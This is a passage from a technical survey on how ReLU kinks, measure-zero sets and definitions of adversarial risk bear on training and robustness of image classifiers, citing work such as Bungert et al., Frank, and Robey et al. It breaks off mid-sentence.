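Bertoin and colleagues trained VGG11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR10 with several values of $\text{ReLU}'(0)$ to find out whether the choice affects the result. They used 32-bit numbers and repeated the training ten times for each value. Test accuracy was highest around $\text{ReLU}'(0) = 0$ and fell when the value was more than about 0.1 from zero. The training loss decreased smoothly for $\text{ReLU}'(0) = 0$ but jumped suddenly for other values, and the jumps grew with the value. ResNet18, another convolutional network, was more sensitive, and they could hardly train it for values above 0.2. A fully connected network on MNIST was less sensitive than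 both.

The experiments suggest that 0 is a better choice than 1 for the slope at zero, since even non-zero values well below 1 did harm. This is unexpected because when rounding turns a tiny pre-activation into zero, the true slope is 0 or 1 depending on the lost sign, so either choice should be wrong about half the time. Bertoin and colleagues suggest that a non-zero value makes training chaotic, but say they couldn't find a systematic quantitative description of the effect.

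Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's pre-activations to a fixed mean and spread over the mini-batch, removed the effect completely on VGG11, but some of it remained on ResNet18. Batch normalization made the bifurcation zone larger with 32-bit numbers, though it seemed to make it smaller with 16-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers, then, it probably did not work by keeping pre-activations away from zero, and the number of encounters with kinks is a poor guide to the damage they do. Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, also reduced the effect, though less.

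This matters little for ordinary training in practice, because the standard libraries already use the value that worked best. We know less about robustness, because Bertoin and colleagues measured accuracy only on normal test images. A convention that lowers accuracy on normal images could easily lower it on adversarial ones too, but that is a guess. It would be easy to check by adding a PGD attack to the same experiment.

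### When the minimum is on the kink

Training can also lead to a kink systematically, rather than by accident as in the cases so far, because the minimum may be there. Gradient descent then tends to jump back and forth across the kink, as it did earlier for $|x - b|$. On the loss $|\theta|$, starting at 0.35 with steps of 0.1, it reaches 0.05 after three steps and then alternates between $-0.05$ and 0.05. On a smooth loss such as $\theta^2$, the slope and the steps shrink near the minimum. The slope of $|\theta|$ stays at 1 or $-1$ however close $\theta$ is to zero, so $\theta$ overshoots. It reaches zero only from exact multiples of 0.1, which form a null set. Rounding can make it miss even from these. In 64-bit arithmetic, $0.3 - 0.1 - 0.1 - 0.1$ is about $-3 \times 10^{-17}$, because neither 0.3 nor 0.1 has an exact binary representation.

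Kumar (2024), in *GD doesn't make the cut*, proves this for many weights at once. The loss is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, the learning rate $\alpha$ is constant, and the initial weights are uniform between $-1$ and 1. With probability one, no weight is ever exactly zero. Each weight eventually alternates between $r$ and $r - \alpha\lambda$, for some $r$ between 0 and $\alpha\lambda$.

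This matters in practice because people add this term to a training loss to push unnecessary weights to zero, so that they can delete them. The jumps have length $\alpha\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$, which should push harder, also leaves the weights further from zero. In Kumar's example, a weight starts at 0.5053 with a learning rate of 0.01. With $\lambda = 1$ it ends up alternating between 0.0053 and $-0.0047$, while with $\lambda = 100$ it alternates between its starting value and $-0.4947$.

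Kumar observed the same pattern in a real network, VGG16, after further training on CIFAR10 with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.003. With $\lambda = 2$, fewer than 0.2% of the weights ended within $10^{-5}$ of zero. With a much smaller $\lambda$, which the paper gives as 0.002 in one place and 0.0002 in another, more than 90% did.

The formula for the jumps predicts these numbers quite well. For $\lambda = 2$ the jumps are 0.006 long. If the weights are spread evenly over that length, about $10^{-5}/0.006$, or 0.17%, of them are within $10^{-5}$ of zero. For either version of the smaller $\lambda$, the jumps are shorter than $10^{-5}$, so all weights driven mainly by the penalty should be within $10^{-5}$ of zero.

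Jumping around a minimum isn't a serious problem if the learning rate decreases, because the jumps shrink too. But the convergence theorems also need the learning rates to add up to infinity. Kumar points out that common training schedules violate this condition, because they cut the rate by a constant factor at fixed intervals, which makes the total finite. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that training with these schedules ends near the minimum, although the finite total is unlikely to stop it far away, because real schedules use each rate for thousands of steps.

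As noted earlier, Laurent and von Brecht proved that, with the hinge loss, every local minimum is either on a kink or in a region where the loss is constant, possibly on that region's boundary. This is because, as long as no unit switches on or off, the loss is linear in each layer's weights when the other layers are held fixed. A function of this type has no minimum in the interior of a region unless it is constant there. For example, the product of two weights, $w_1 w_2$, has zero slope at the origin, but it increases along one diagonal and decreases along the other.

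Laurent and von Brecht call minima "flat" if they lie in or on the edge of a region with constant loss, and "sharp" otherwise. They prove that the loss at a sharp minimum is always positive. The hinge loss of an example is exactly zero once its score is on the correct side by at least 1, and large networks can usually achieve this for all of their training data. For such networks the best parameters are therefore flat minima, and training that ends at a sharp minimum has not reached the lowest possible loss. If a fully connected network with leaky ReLUs (which have a small positive slope below zero, unlike ReLUs) cannot reach zero loss, then every local minimum is sharp for all but exceptional data.

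This result may not carry over to networks in practice. The theorem doesn't cover the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use and which is smooth and never exactly zero. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of training inputs, whereas adversarial training changes them constantly. But adversarial training is harder than ordinary training, so it probably fails to reach zero loss more often, and that is when minima tend to lie on kinks.

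A sharp minimum can also matter to an attacker. If a unit's pre-activation is zero for a training image, that image lies on the unit's boundary in input space. Training that moves the parameters to a kink may therefore move a boundary onto a training image, as with $|x - b|$, where the best $b$ was the training input 0.3. An attack on this image would start on a kink, or very close to one if training is still oscillating around the minimum. It is unclear whether this happens often enough in large networks to affect attacks. Laurent and von Brecht prove theorems only about the loss, and Kumar measured the training loss and the size of the weights but not robustness.

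### Starting inside a null set

The theorems about random starts say nothing about a programmer who chooses the initial weights by hand. Consider a network with two hidden units,

$$v_1 \, \text{ReLU}(w_1 x) + v_2 \, \text{ReLU}(w_2 x),$$

and suppose it should output 1 at both $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. The weights $v_1 = v_2 = 1$, $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$ do this perfectly. But if we start with $w_1 = w_2$ and $v_1 = v_2$, the two units compute the same thing and receive the same gradients, so they remain equal after every update. Together they are then just one unit with twice the output. This unit is off at one of the two inputs at least, so the network outputs 0 there no matter how long we train it.

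The parameters with $w_1 = w_2$ and $v_1 = v_2$ form a plane in a four-dimensional space, so they have measure zero. A random start avoids this plane with probability one, but gradient descent that starts in it never leaves. Kinks are not the cause, since the gradients are correct and the same thing happens with smooth units. If all parameters start at zero, only the bias of the output layer ever changes. This is because the gradient of each hidden unit's weights has the unit's outgoing weight as a factor, the gradient of the outgoing weight has the unit's output as a factor, and both factors are zero.

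People know about this problem and choose weights at random to avoid it. But they often set all biases to the same constant, as Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) note in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*. If the constant is zero, the initial parameters are in a null set after all, and this one does involve kinks. Suppose a convolutional network trains on MNIST, with black stored as 0. Wherever the input patch of a first-layer unit is entirely black, the unit's pre-activation equals its bias, which is exactly zero, whatever the weights are. Most MNIST images have black margins, so backpropagation would use $\text{ReLU}'(0)$ for many units in the first step. The bias normally moves away from zero in that step, because other patches also contribute to its gradient, so the effect is unlikely to last.

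Grosse and colleagues study maliciously chosen initial weights. Their attacker can reorder the weights within each layer but can't change their values or the training data. The mean, variance and histogram therefore stay the same, and a user who checks them will notice nothing. The new order groups the weights so that most units in the affected layers output zero for almost any input. Units that are always off have a zero gradient, so training can't repair them.

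They trained 50 networks per setting and compared them with networks that started from the same random weights in the original order. On MNIST, the attack could limit accuracy to about 50%, when it is normally above 98%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, accuracy fell from over 90% to slightly more than 50%. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR10, it fell from 65% to about 50%.

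The attack had to disable nearly every unit to work. Ten active units were enough to learn MNIST with normal accuracy, and twelve were enough for Fashion-MNIST. In a milder version, where each unit had some chance of being active, fully connected networks either failed completely or reached normal accuracy after longer training. So gradient descent can recover from a bad initialization as long as some units still pass gradient.

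The starts with bad orderings have positive measure, because changing each weight by a tiny amount leaves the ordering the same. Yet they practically never occur by chance. For just 100 weights, the probability that the smaller half ends up in one particular half of the positions is $50! \, 50!/100!$, or about $10^{-29}$. The first layer of the MNIST network has over 300,000 weights, which gives a probability below $10^{-90{,}000}$. The all-zero start has probability exactly zero under a random draw, but a programmer who forgets to initialize the weights gets it. Measure zero is therefore a poor guide to which starts to worry about, because that depends on how somebody chooses the start.

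Grosse and colleagues measured accuracy and training time, not adversarial robustness. Research linking initialization to robustness considers more ordinary starting weights. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) derives an upper bound on adversarial risk that depends on the size of the initial weights and the number of training epochs. The initial weights affect the bound less as training continues, but the risk itself need not follow the same pattern. The result concerns the scale of ordinary initial weights, not null sets.

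*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that adversarial training can fail when the perturbation ball is large, and that it works better if it starts from the weights of a network that is already robust to smaller perturbations. The theorems seem to apply here if the earlier training began at random, even though the second phase starts from a single weight vector, which is a null set. We can treat the two phases as one long run, so the argument that a random start avoids the bad parameters seems to cover both.

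## Can a measure-zero set of inputs make a classifier non-robust?

After training, an attacker searches the perturbation ball around an input for a misclassified point. Errors on a measure-zero set of inputs can make some classifiers completely non-robust, but not a network whose scores are continuous functions of the input, except where scores tie exactly.

### Wrong only at rational points

Suppose a classifier $h$ gives the correct answer everywhere except at inputs whose coordinates are all fractions. Its standard risk and adversarial risk are

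$$R(h) = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big[h(x) \neq y\big], \qquad R_\varepsilon(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{h(x+\delta) \neq y\}\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so a single error anywhere in the ball makes the supremum 1.

These inputs form a null set, like the rational numbers on the real line, so $R(h) = 0$ whenever the data have a density. But every ball around an input $x$, however small, contains such inputs. Some of them have the same correct label as $x$, unless $x$ lies exactly on the border between two classes. So $R_\varepsilon(h) = 1$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$.

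*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) gives a one-dimensional example. Its classifier is supposed to recognize the sign of a number, and it does so for irrational numbers but gives the opposite answer for rational ones. On a computer, where every number is rational, this classifier would always be wrong.

For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the set of errors doesn't need to be dense. If inputs lie between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every input is within $\varepsilon$ of an error when the errors are at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The same is true for images if the classifier errs whenever the first pixel has exactly one of these five values. The errors then lie on five flat surfaces with zero volume, and the attacker only has to change one pixel.

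### Supremum and essential supremum

We could try to exclude such examples by replacing the supremum with the essential supremum, which ignores null sets. An error then counts only if the misclassified inputs in the ball have positive volume. The classifier that errs at rational points would have zero risk under this definition, although an attacker could still fool it starting from any input.

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, study how the two versions differ. They describe a classifier with labels 0 and 1 by the set $A$ of inputs labeled 1. If the data have a density, changing $A$ by a null set doesn't change the standard risk, but it can change the adversarial risk.

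Their perimeter formula shows where the difference comes from. Let $w_0$ and $w_1$ be the shares of the two classes in the data, and $\varrho_0$ and $\varrho_1$ the distributions of their inputs. Then

$$R_\varepsilon(A) = R(A) + \varepsilon \, \text{Per}_\varepsilon(A),$$

$$\text{Per}_\varepsilon(A) = \frac{w_0}{\varepsilon}\,\varrho_0\big(x \notin A,\ \text{dist}(x, A) < \varepsilon\big) + \frac{w_1}{\varepsilon}\,\varrho_1\big(x \in A,\ \text{dist}(x, A^c) < \varepsilon\big),$$

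where $A^c$ is the set of inputs with label 0. Multiplied by $\varepsilon$, the perimeter is the probability of drawing an input that the classifier gets right but that lies within $\varepsilon$ of the other label. These inputs form a strip of width $\varepsilon$ along the border of $A$. Dividing the strip's area by its width gives roughly the length of the border, weighted by the data.

Suppose all data have label 0 and are uniform between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If $A$ is the interval from 0.3 to 0.5, the strips run from 0.2 to 0.3 and from 0.5 to 0.6, so the perimeter is $0.2/0.1 = 2$, one for each end. If $A$ is the single point 0.3, the strips run from 0.2 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 0.4, and the perimeter is again 2. A single wrong point therefore adds as much to the adversarial risk as the border of an interval, though it adds nothing to the standard risk. If $A$ is the set of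 rational numbers between 0 and 1, the perimeter is $1/\varepsilon$, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

The essential supremum also depends on which sets count as null. If these are the sets with zero probability under the data distribution, the attacker can't use inputs outside the support of that distribution. Bungert and colleagues give an example with two data points where this leaves the attacker unable to do anything. They therefore use a reference measure that gives positive weight to every region within $\varepsilon$ of the data, such as the data distribution plus a Gaussian.

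### Why a smooth optimal classifier exists

Since null sets can change the adversarial risk, it isn't obvious that any classifier minimizes it. The usual proof takes a sequence of classifiers whose risks approach the lowest possible value and shows that a limit attains it, but such a limit determines a classifier only up to null sets.

Bungert and colleagues first solve the problem with the essential supremum and then relabel some points. If a data point's ball has label 1 except on a null set, they give the whole ball label 1, and they treat label 0 the same way. These changes never conflict, because two overlapping open balls share a region of positive volume, which can't have label 1 almost everywhere and label 0 almost everywhere. In all other balls, both labels already occupy positive volume, so the supremum and the essential supremum agree. The relabeled classifier differs from the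 first one only on a null set, and no classifier has a lower adversarial risk.

The argument requires open balls. Suppose two equally likely data points have different labels and are exactly $2\varepsilon$ apart. The closed $\varepsilon$-balls around them share the midpoint, and whichever label it gets is wrong for one of the data points. This single point makes the adversarial risk at least one half, whereas using the essential supremum gives zero. The conflict disappears if the balls are open, or if they are closed but the data points are slightly further apart.

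An optimal classifier also doesn't need isolated points or thin hairs. Suppose we keep only the parts of $A$ covered by balls of radius $\varepsilon$ that lie inside $A$. Points with label 0 are at least as safe as before, because $A$ has not grown. A point with label 1 was safe only if the entire $\varepsilon$-ball around it lay in $A$, and we have kept all of these balls. The adversarial risk therefore can't increase. Doing the same to $A^c$ fills pinholes and narrow cracks in $A$.

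Bungert and colleagues prove that for Euclidean distance, some optimal classifier has a boundary whose tangent exists everywhere and changes direction continuously (the boundary is locally the graph of a $C^{1,1/3}$ function). This holds for both finite data sets and densities. Other optimal classifiers may be irregular, because labels far from all the data don't affect the risk. The theorem is about arbitrary sets, so it doesn't establish whether a network can represent the smooth classifier or whether training would find it.

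### A continuous network errs on a region or not at all

A network usually computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, let $g(x)$ be the score of $y$ minus the highest other score. The network is strictly wrong where $g$ is negative. ReLU, max-pooling and weighted sums are continuous, so $g$ is continuous for any network built from them.

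Suppose the network is strictly wrong at some point $x'$ in the perturbation ball, with $g(x') = -m$ for some $m > 0$. By continuity, there is a radius $r > 0$ such that $g$ is below $-m/2$ everywhere within $r$ of $x'$. The network is therefore wrong on an open set, which has positive volume. If $x'$ lies on the edge of the perturbation ball, only part of this set is inside, but that part still has positive volume. Even at a corner of an $n$-dimensional box, where FGSM usually ends, a fraction $2^{-n}$ of a small ball around the corner lies inside the box.

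The proof uses continuity but no derivatives, so it doesn't matter whether $x'$ is on a kink. The same reasoning applies to a continuous loss such as the cross-entropy. If the loss reaches a certain value at one point, it is as close as we like to that value on a region with positive volume. Its supremum and essential supremum are therefore equal in every perturbation ball.

Positive volume can still be extremely small. Suppose that changing every pixel by at most $t$ changes $g$ by at most $Kt$. If $x'$ is a corner of the box, the network is then wrong at every point of the box whose pixels all differ by less than $m/K$ from those of $x'$. These points take up a share

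$$\left(\frac{m}{2K\varepsilon}\right)^n$$

of the box, as long as $m/K$ is at most $2\varepsilon$. A CIFAR10 image has $n = 3072$ values. If $m/K$ is a tenth of $\varepsilon$, the share is $20^{-3072}$, or about $10^{-3997}$. This is only a lower bound, and the true region may be much larger, but it shows that continuity doesn't guarantee that random testing will find an error.

There are two exceptions to the result. One is a tie, $g(x') = 0$, that the software resolves in favour of the wrong label, as happened at the input 0.3 in the first section's example. Changing an output bias makes such an error disappear or spread to a region. When $g(x) = |x - 0.3| + c$, the network is never wrong for $c > 0$, wrong at one point at most for $c = 0$, and wrong on an interval of width $2|c|$ for $c < 0$. More generally, a ball can have an isolated tie of this kind only if the lowest value of $g$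 in it is zero. Adding a constant $c$ to the correct class's score shifts this lowest value by $c$, so at most one value of $c$ can produce such a tie in a given ball. For a whole data distribution, at most countably many values of $c$ can produce one with positive probability, so a randomly drawn $c$ avoids them all.

The other exception is a discontinuous component, such as a quantiser, which rounds a signal to a few levels. Let $H(z)$ be 1 for $z \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. Then

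$$H(x - 0.3) + H(0.3 - x) - 1$$

is 1 at $x = 0.3$ and 0 everywhere else, so two steps are enough to create an error at a single point. Ten would create the five errors that made every input between 0 and 1 vulnerable. k-winners-take-all units, which keep only the largest signals in a layer, also jump. Rounding makes the computed scores of any network jump too, but only by tiny amounts, which matter when scores are nearly tied.

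### Are adversarial examples like the rational numbers?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, suggested that adversarial inputs might be so improbable that test sets hardly ever contain them, yet dense like the rational numbers, so that almost every test image has one nearby. They described the probability as extremely low, not zero, and offered this only as a possible explanation. Tanay and Griffin object that it doesn't explain why a network would learn such a strange rule.

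The comparison can't be literally true for a ReLU network. By the continuity argument, its errors, apart from ties, fill regions with positive volume. They can't be dense either, unless the network is wrong almost everywhere. To see this, fix the correct label. The inputs at which the network returns another label form finitely many polyhedra. If these polyhedra came arbitrarily close to every input, adding their faces would have to fill the whole space. Faces have no volume, so the polyhedra would already cover everything except a null set. (Other continuous functions can have dense errors with small volume. For example, we can put an interval around every fraction and choose the lengths so that they add up to very little.)

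The evidence fits well with the weaker claim that adversarial inputs take up a small part of each ball, but that nearly every ball contains some. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR10 network with perturbations of at most 8/255 per pixel value. For 79% of the test images, at least 99% of random perturbations left the answer correct. Against PGD, the network was right on only 1.25% of the images. So at least 77% of the test images had errors in their ball that random sampling would seldom find.

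An error region with a simple shape can be small and still lie close to most inputs. Suppose the data are standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and a classifier errs whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2.33. The error region is then a half-space containing 1% of inputs. The average distance from a random input to this region is about 2.33, while a typical input has length $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$, so changing an input by a few percent of its length is usually enough to cause an error.

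Later explanations don't depend on isolated points either. *Explaining and Harnessing* (2014) attributes adversarial examples to linear behaviour. If a linear score has $n$ weights of average size $m$, changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which is large when $n$ is large. Tanay and Griffin reply that the score before the change also grows with $n$. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels per side and found that a linear classifier was about as easy to fool as before, measured by the change per pixel. They argue instead that adversarial examples exist when the class boundary passes close to the data, which can happen when the boundary tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary.

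*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that adversarial examples that change only a few pixels arise naturally when a network divides a high-dimensional space into a bounded number of labelled regions. The comparison with the rational numbers would instead require infinitely many regions. The idea that adversarial inputs are improbable lasted longer than that comparison. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a later hypothesis that they have low probability under the data distribution, as well as work proposing that they can also occur where the data are dense.

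### When two optimal classifiers count as the same

A Bayes classifier minimizes standard risk, and an adversarial Bayes classifier minimizes adversarial risk. In ordinary classification, two classifiers count as the same if they agree almost everywhere. This criterion doesn't suit adversarial Bayes classifiers, because two classifiers that agree almost everywhere can have different adversarial risks. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) therefore proposes a different criterion.

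Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the sets that two adversarial Bayes classifiers label "plus". The classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if every measurable set that contains $A_1 \cap A_2$ and lies within $A_1 \cup A_2$ is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. This means we can relabel any measurable subset of the inputs on which they disagree without increasing the adversarial risk. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy.

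In one of Frank's examples, the minus data have density $\frac{1}{5}$ between $-\frac{1}{4}$ and $\frac{1}{4}$ and make up 10% of the total. The plus data have density $\frac{3}{5}$ on both sides, out to $-1$ and $1$. The ordinary Bayes classifier separates the classes perfectly. But an attacker who can move inputs by $\varepsilon = \frac{1}{8}$ can make it misclassify the data near the borders, which are 15% of all data on the plus side and 5% on the minus side, so its adversarial risk is 0.20. A classifier that always predicts "plus" has an adversarial risk of 0.10, which is optimal.

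We can relabel any subset of the interval from $-\frac{1}{8}$ to $\frac{1}{8}$ as "minus" without changing this risk, whether it is one point, all the rational numbers in the interval or the whole interval. Practically no plus data lie within $\frac{1}{8}$ of the interval, so the new labels don't help the attacker, who can still move almost every minus input to a point labelled "plus". But if we relabel the single point $\frac{1}{2}$ as "minus", the attacker can move all plus data between $\frac{3}{8}$ and $\frac{5}{8}$ to it, and the risk rises by 0.15 to 0.25, which more than doubles it.

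Equivalent classifiers can differ in ordinary accuracy. Always answering "plus" gives a standard risk of 0.10, and answering "minus" on the whole interval reduces it to 0.05. Frank suggests that choosing carefully among adversarial Bayes classifiers could reduce the accuracy lost in making a classifier robust.

For one-dimensional data with densities, Frank proves that every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent to one whose plus and minus regions are all intervals longer than $2\varepsilon$. Wild null sets can therefore appear in an optimal classifier only where they are harmless. If a plus interval begins at $a$, and the densities $p_0$ of the minus data and $p_1$ of the plus data are continuous at the relevant points, then

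$$p_1(a + \varepsilon) = p_0(a - \varepsilon).$$

Moving $a$ slightly to the right exposes more plus data near $a + \varepsilon$ to attack and protects minus data near $a - \varepsilon$. These effects balance at the optimum.

Uniqueness up to degeneracy also matters for training, which minimizes a convex loss instead of the number of errors. Adversarial training is consistent if driving the adversarial loss to its minimum also drives the adversarial risk to its minimum. According to Frank, follow-up work shows that, for data with a density, adversarial training with a convex loss is consistent exactly when uniqueness up to degeneracy holds.

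### Tolerating a fraction of bad perturbations

The essential supremum disregards errors with no volume. Robey and colleagues go further and disregard errors that occupy a small positive share $\rho$ of the ball. They draw the perturbation $\delta$ from a fixed distribution, for example the uniform one, and minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\mathbb{P}_{\delta}[h(x+\delta) \neq y] > \rho\big\}\Big].$$

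An input counts as an error only if more than a fraction $\rho$ of its perturbations produce a wrong answer. For other losses, the $\rho$-essential supremum replaces the supremum. It is the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction $\rho$ of the perturbations. With $\rho = 0$, it is the ordinary essential supremum.

They argue for this definition on the grounds that a few rare perturbations make adversarial training less accurate and increase the number of examples it needs. For two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions and perturbations of length up to $\varepsilon$, they compare the best linear classifier under this definition with the ordinary Bayes classifier. The extra risk shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ for any fixed $\rho$ above 0 and up to $\frac{1}{2}$, but doesn't vanish for $\rho = 0$. They also construct learning problems for which robustness to most perturbations requires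 far fewer training examples than robustness to all of them.

This advantage isn't general. In ordinary learning, if a class of classifiers has a finite VC dimension (the largest number of inputs the class can label in every possible way), choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors is guaranteed to work, given enough data. But for every $\rho$, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, construct a class with VC dimension at most 1 for which no method that picks a classifier from the class can reliably learn robustness at level $\rho$. Each classifier in their construction errs on exactly a fraction $\rho$ of certain balls, and a tiny additional region determines whether it exceeds the limit. Very small regions can therefore still be decisive when the threshold is $\rho$ instead of zero. The difficulty disappears if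 the loss increases gradually with the fraction of bad perturbations.

For security, the relevant objection is that an attacker will search for the bad perturbations the definition permits. Robey and colleagues' results support this objection, although they present their method as a compromise between average and worst-case performance. They train on the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations, and estimate this average by random sampling. On CIFAR10, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the percentages of test images classified correctly were as follows.

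| Training | Unperturbed | Random perturbations | Correct for at least 99% of perturbations | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38 | 84.15 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The probabilistically robust network did best on probabilistic robustness, but under attack it was no better than the undefended network. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, it kept 26% accuracy against PGD, while the adversarially trained network kept 94%. A smaller $\rho$ made the networks more robust to attacks but somewhat reduced their ordinary accuracy.

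The Gaussian example helps explain the gap. For a linear classifier, the bad perturbations form a cap of the ball with a flat boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre, so a cap with 1% of the volume begins only about $0.042\varepsilon$ from the centre. A classifier can therefore be correct for 99% of perturbations even though its boundary is that close to the input and an attacker can move 24 times as far. Keeping the boundary even $\varepsilon/2$ away would require a $\rho$ below $10^{-190}$, which is too small to check by sampling.

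Probabilistic robustness is therefore a sensible goal when perturbations are random, as with sensor noise. Raman and colleagues call the opponent in this setting a "lazy adversary", who draws one perturbation at random instead of looking for the worst one.

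## What about inputs that the data never produce?

Random perturbations can land anywhere in the perturbation ball, but test inputs land only where the data distribution puts them, which may be a very small part of the space. Suppose the top left pixel is black in every image that the data distribution produces. These images all lie in a set with zero volume, because their first coordinate is exactly 0. Images with a brighter top left pixel make up the entire volume of the space but have zero probability. A set's volume therefore doesn't determine how much of the data it contains. An attacker can turn an image that the distribution produces into one that it never produces by brightening that single pixel.

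### Two points on a line

Bungert and colleagues use two data points to show how much ignoring inputs that the data never produce can change the adversarial risk. Half of the data are at $-1$ with label 0, and the other half are at 1 with label 1. The classifier returns 1 for $x \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. If the essential supremum ignores every set with zero probability under the data, the attacker can move an input only to the other data point, which is 2 away, so the adversarial risk is 0 for every $\varepsilon$ below 2.

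A real attacker can move an input to any point less than $\varepsilon$ away. This makes no difference while $\varepsilon$ is at most 1. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1, the attacker can push both inputs across 0, and the risk jumps from 0 to 1. Every classifier then has a risk of at least one half, because the attacker can move both inputs to the same point, 0, as with the shared midpoint in the last section. For $\varepsilon$ below 2, Bungert and colleagues attain exactly one half by giving label 1 to the single point 1 and label 0 to the rest of the line.

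Against an attacker confined to the data, the risk can also be zero for both good and bad thresholds. The classifier with its threshold at 0.99 has zero risk against this attacker too, although a real attacker only needs to move the input 1 by slightly more than 0.01 to change its classification.

### Tiny probabilities

We could add Gaussian noise to the test inputs, so that every region with positive volume has a positive probability of being sampled. With enough noisy inputs, we would find a continuous network's errors, apart from exact ties, but this can take a very long time.

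Take noise with a typical length of 1 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR10 image. Its standard deviation in any single direction is $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$. If the network errs on a half-space whose boundary is at distance $r$ from the input, the noise causes an error with probability

$$p = \Phi(-r/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For $r = 0.1$, the boundary is 5.5 standard deviations away and $p$ is about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$. We would need 67 million noisy copies on average to see one error. An attacker who knows the direction gets there with a single step of length 0.1, a tenth of the length of the noise. The noise is longer, but it spreads its length over all 3,072 directions and hardly moves toward the boundary.

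For a flat boundary, we can also use the formula to infer the distance from the error rate, but this doesn't work for curved ones. For example, suppose a network errs on exactly the inputs that are more than 0.9 away from the original. Nearly all noise vectors have a length between 0.95 and 1.05, so almost every noisy copy causes an error, but no attack with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ succeeds.

For regions of any shape, we can still say something about the noisy copies themselves. If a region $E$ has probability $p$ under the noise, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives

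$$\mathbb{P}(\text{a noisy copy lies within } r \text{ of } E) \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r/\sigma\big),$$

with equality for half-spaces. With $p = 1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ and $r = 0.1$, the right-hand side is one half. At least half of the noisy copies therefore lie within 0.1 of the region, whatever its shape. Making the region less probable doesn't help much. Even if $p$ is only $10^{-100}$, half of the copies lie within 0.38 of it.

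If $p$ is exactly zero, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is minus infinity and the inequality is uninformative. It has to be, because a region with zero probability could be empty or, like the set of rational points, come arbitrarily close to every input. A probability of $10^{-100}$ therefore gives us information about robustness that a probability of zero doesn't, although no experiment could distinguish the two.

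### When the data allow robustness

The inequality is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many dimensions nearly all of the probability lies close to any set that isn't too improbable. For Gaussian data, errors would therefore lie near most test inputs, as in the half-space example in the last section. Images are not Gaussian, so the conclusion depends on how they are distributed. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) cites work by Shafahi and colleagues, among others, showing that no robust classifier exists for certain data distributions. It also cites a result by Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier can exist only if the data concentrate in a subset with small volume.

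Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, calculate the limit for one distribution of this kind. The data form $K$ equally likely Gaussian clusters in $D$ dimensions, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres are orthogonal unit vectors, so any two are $\sqrt{2}$ apart. The noise around a centre has a typical length of $\alpha$, or $\alpha/\sqrt{D}$ in any single direction.

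No classifier can withstand perturbations of length $\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.71$. Suppose an attacker shifts two clusters, one from each class, halfway toward each other. The shifted clusters have the same distribution, so a classifier can't be right about both. If each class has half of the clusters, we can pair them all up this way, and any classifier will get at least half of the shifted inputs wrong.

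If $\alpha/\sqrt{D}$ is small, perturbations slightly shorter than the distance from a centre to the boundary are harmless for the classifier that picks the nearest centre. With $\alpha = 1$ and $D = 3072$, the noise is longer than that distance, which is about 0.7. But the noise's standard deviation in the direction of the boundary is only 0.018, so nearly all inputs stay about 0.7 away from the boundary.

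Robust classifiers therefore exist for data that leave most of the input space empty. But the training data include no examples from the empty part, so the classifier's outputs there depend on the training method.

### Training on the two points

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study the same two data points, $-1$ and 1, and ask where gradient descent puts the threshold. Their network is

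$$\text{ReLU}(w_1 x + b_1) - \text{ReLU}(w_2 x + b_2),$$

and a positive output means that the input belongs to the class of the point 1. They prove that once the loss is low enough for both points to be on the correct side, the threshold converges to 0, the most robust position. For almost all starting values, however, its distance from 0 shrinks only like $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps.

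The reason is that each unit ends up active at only one of the two points. When both units are active in between, the output is zero at

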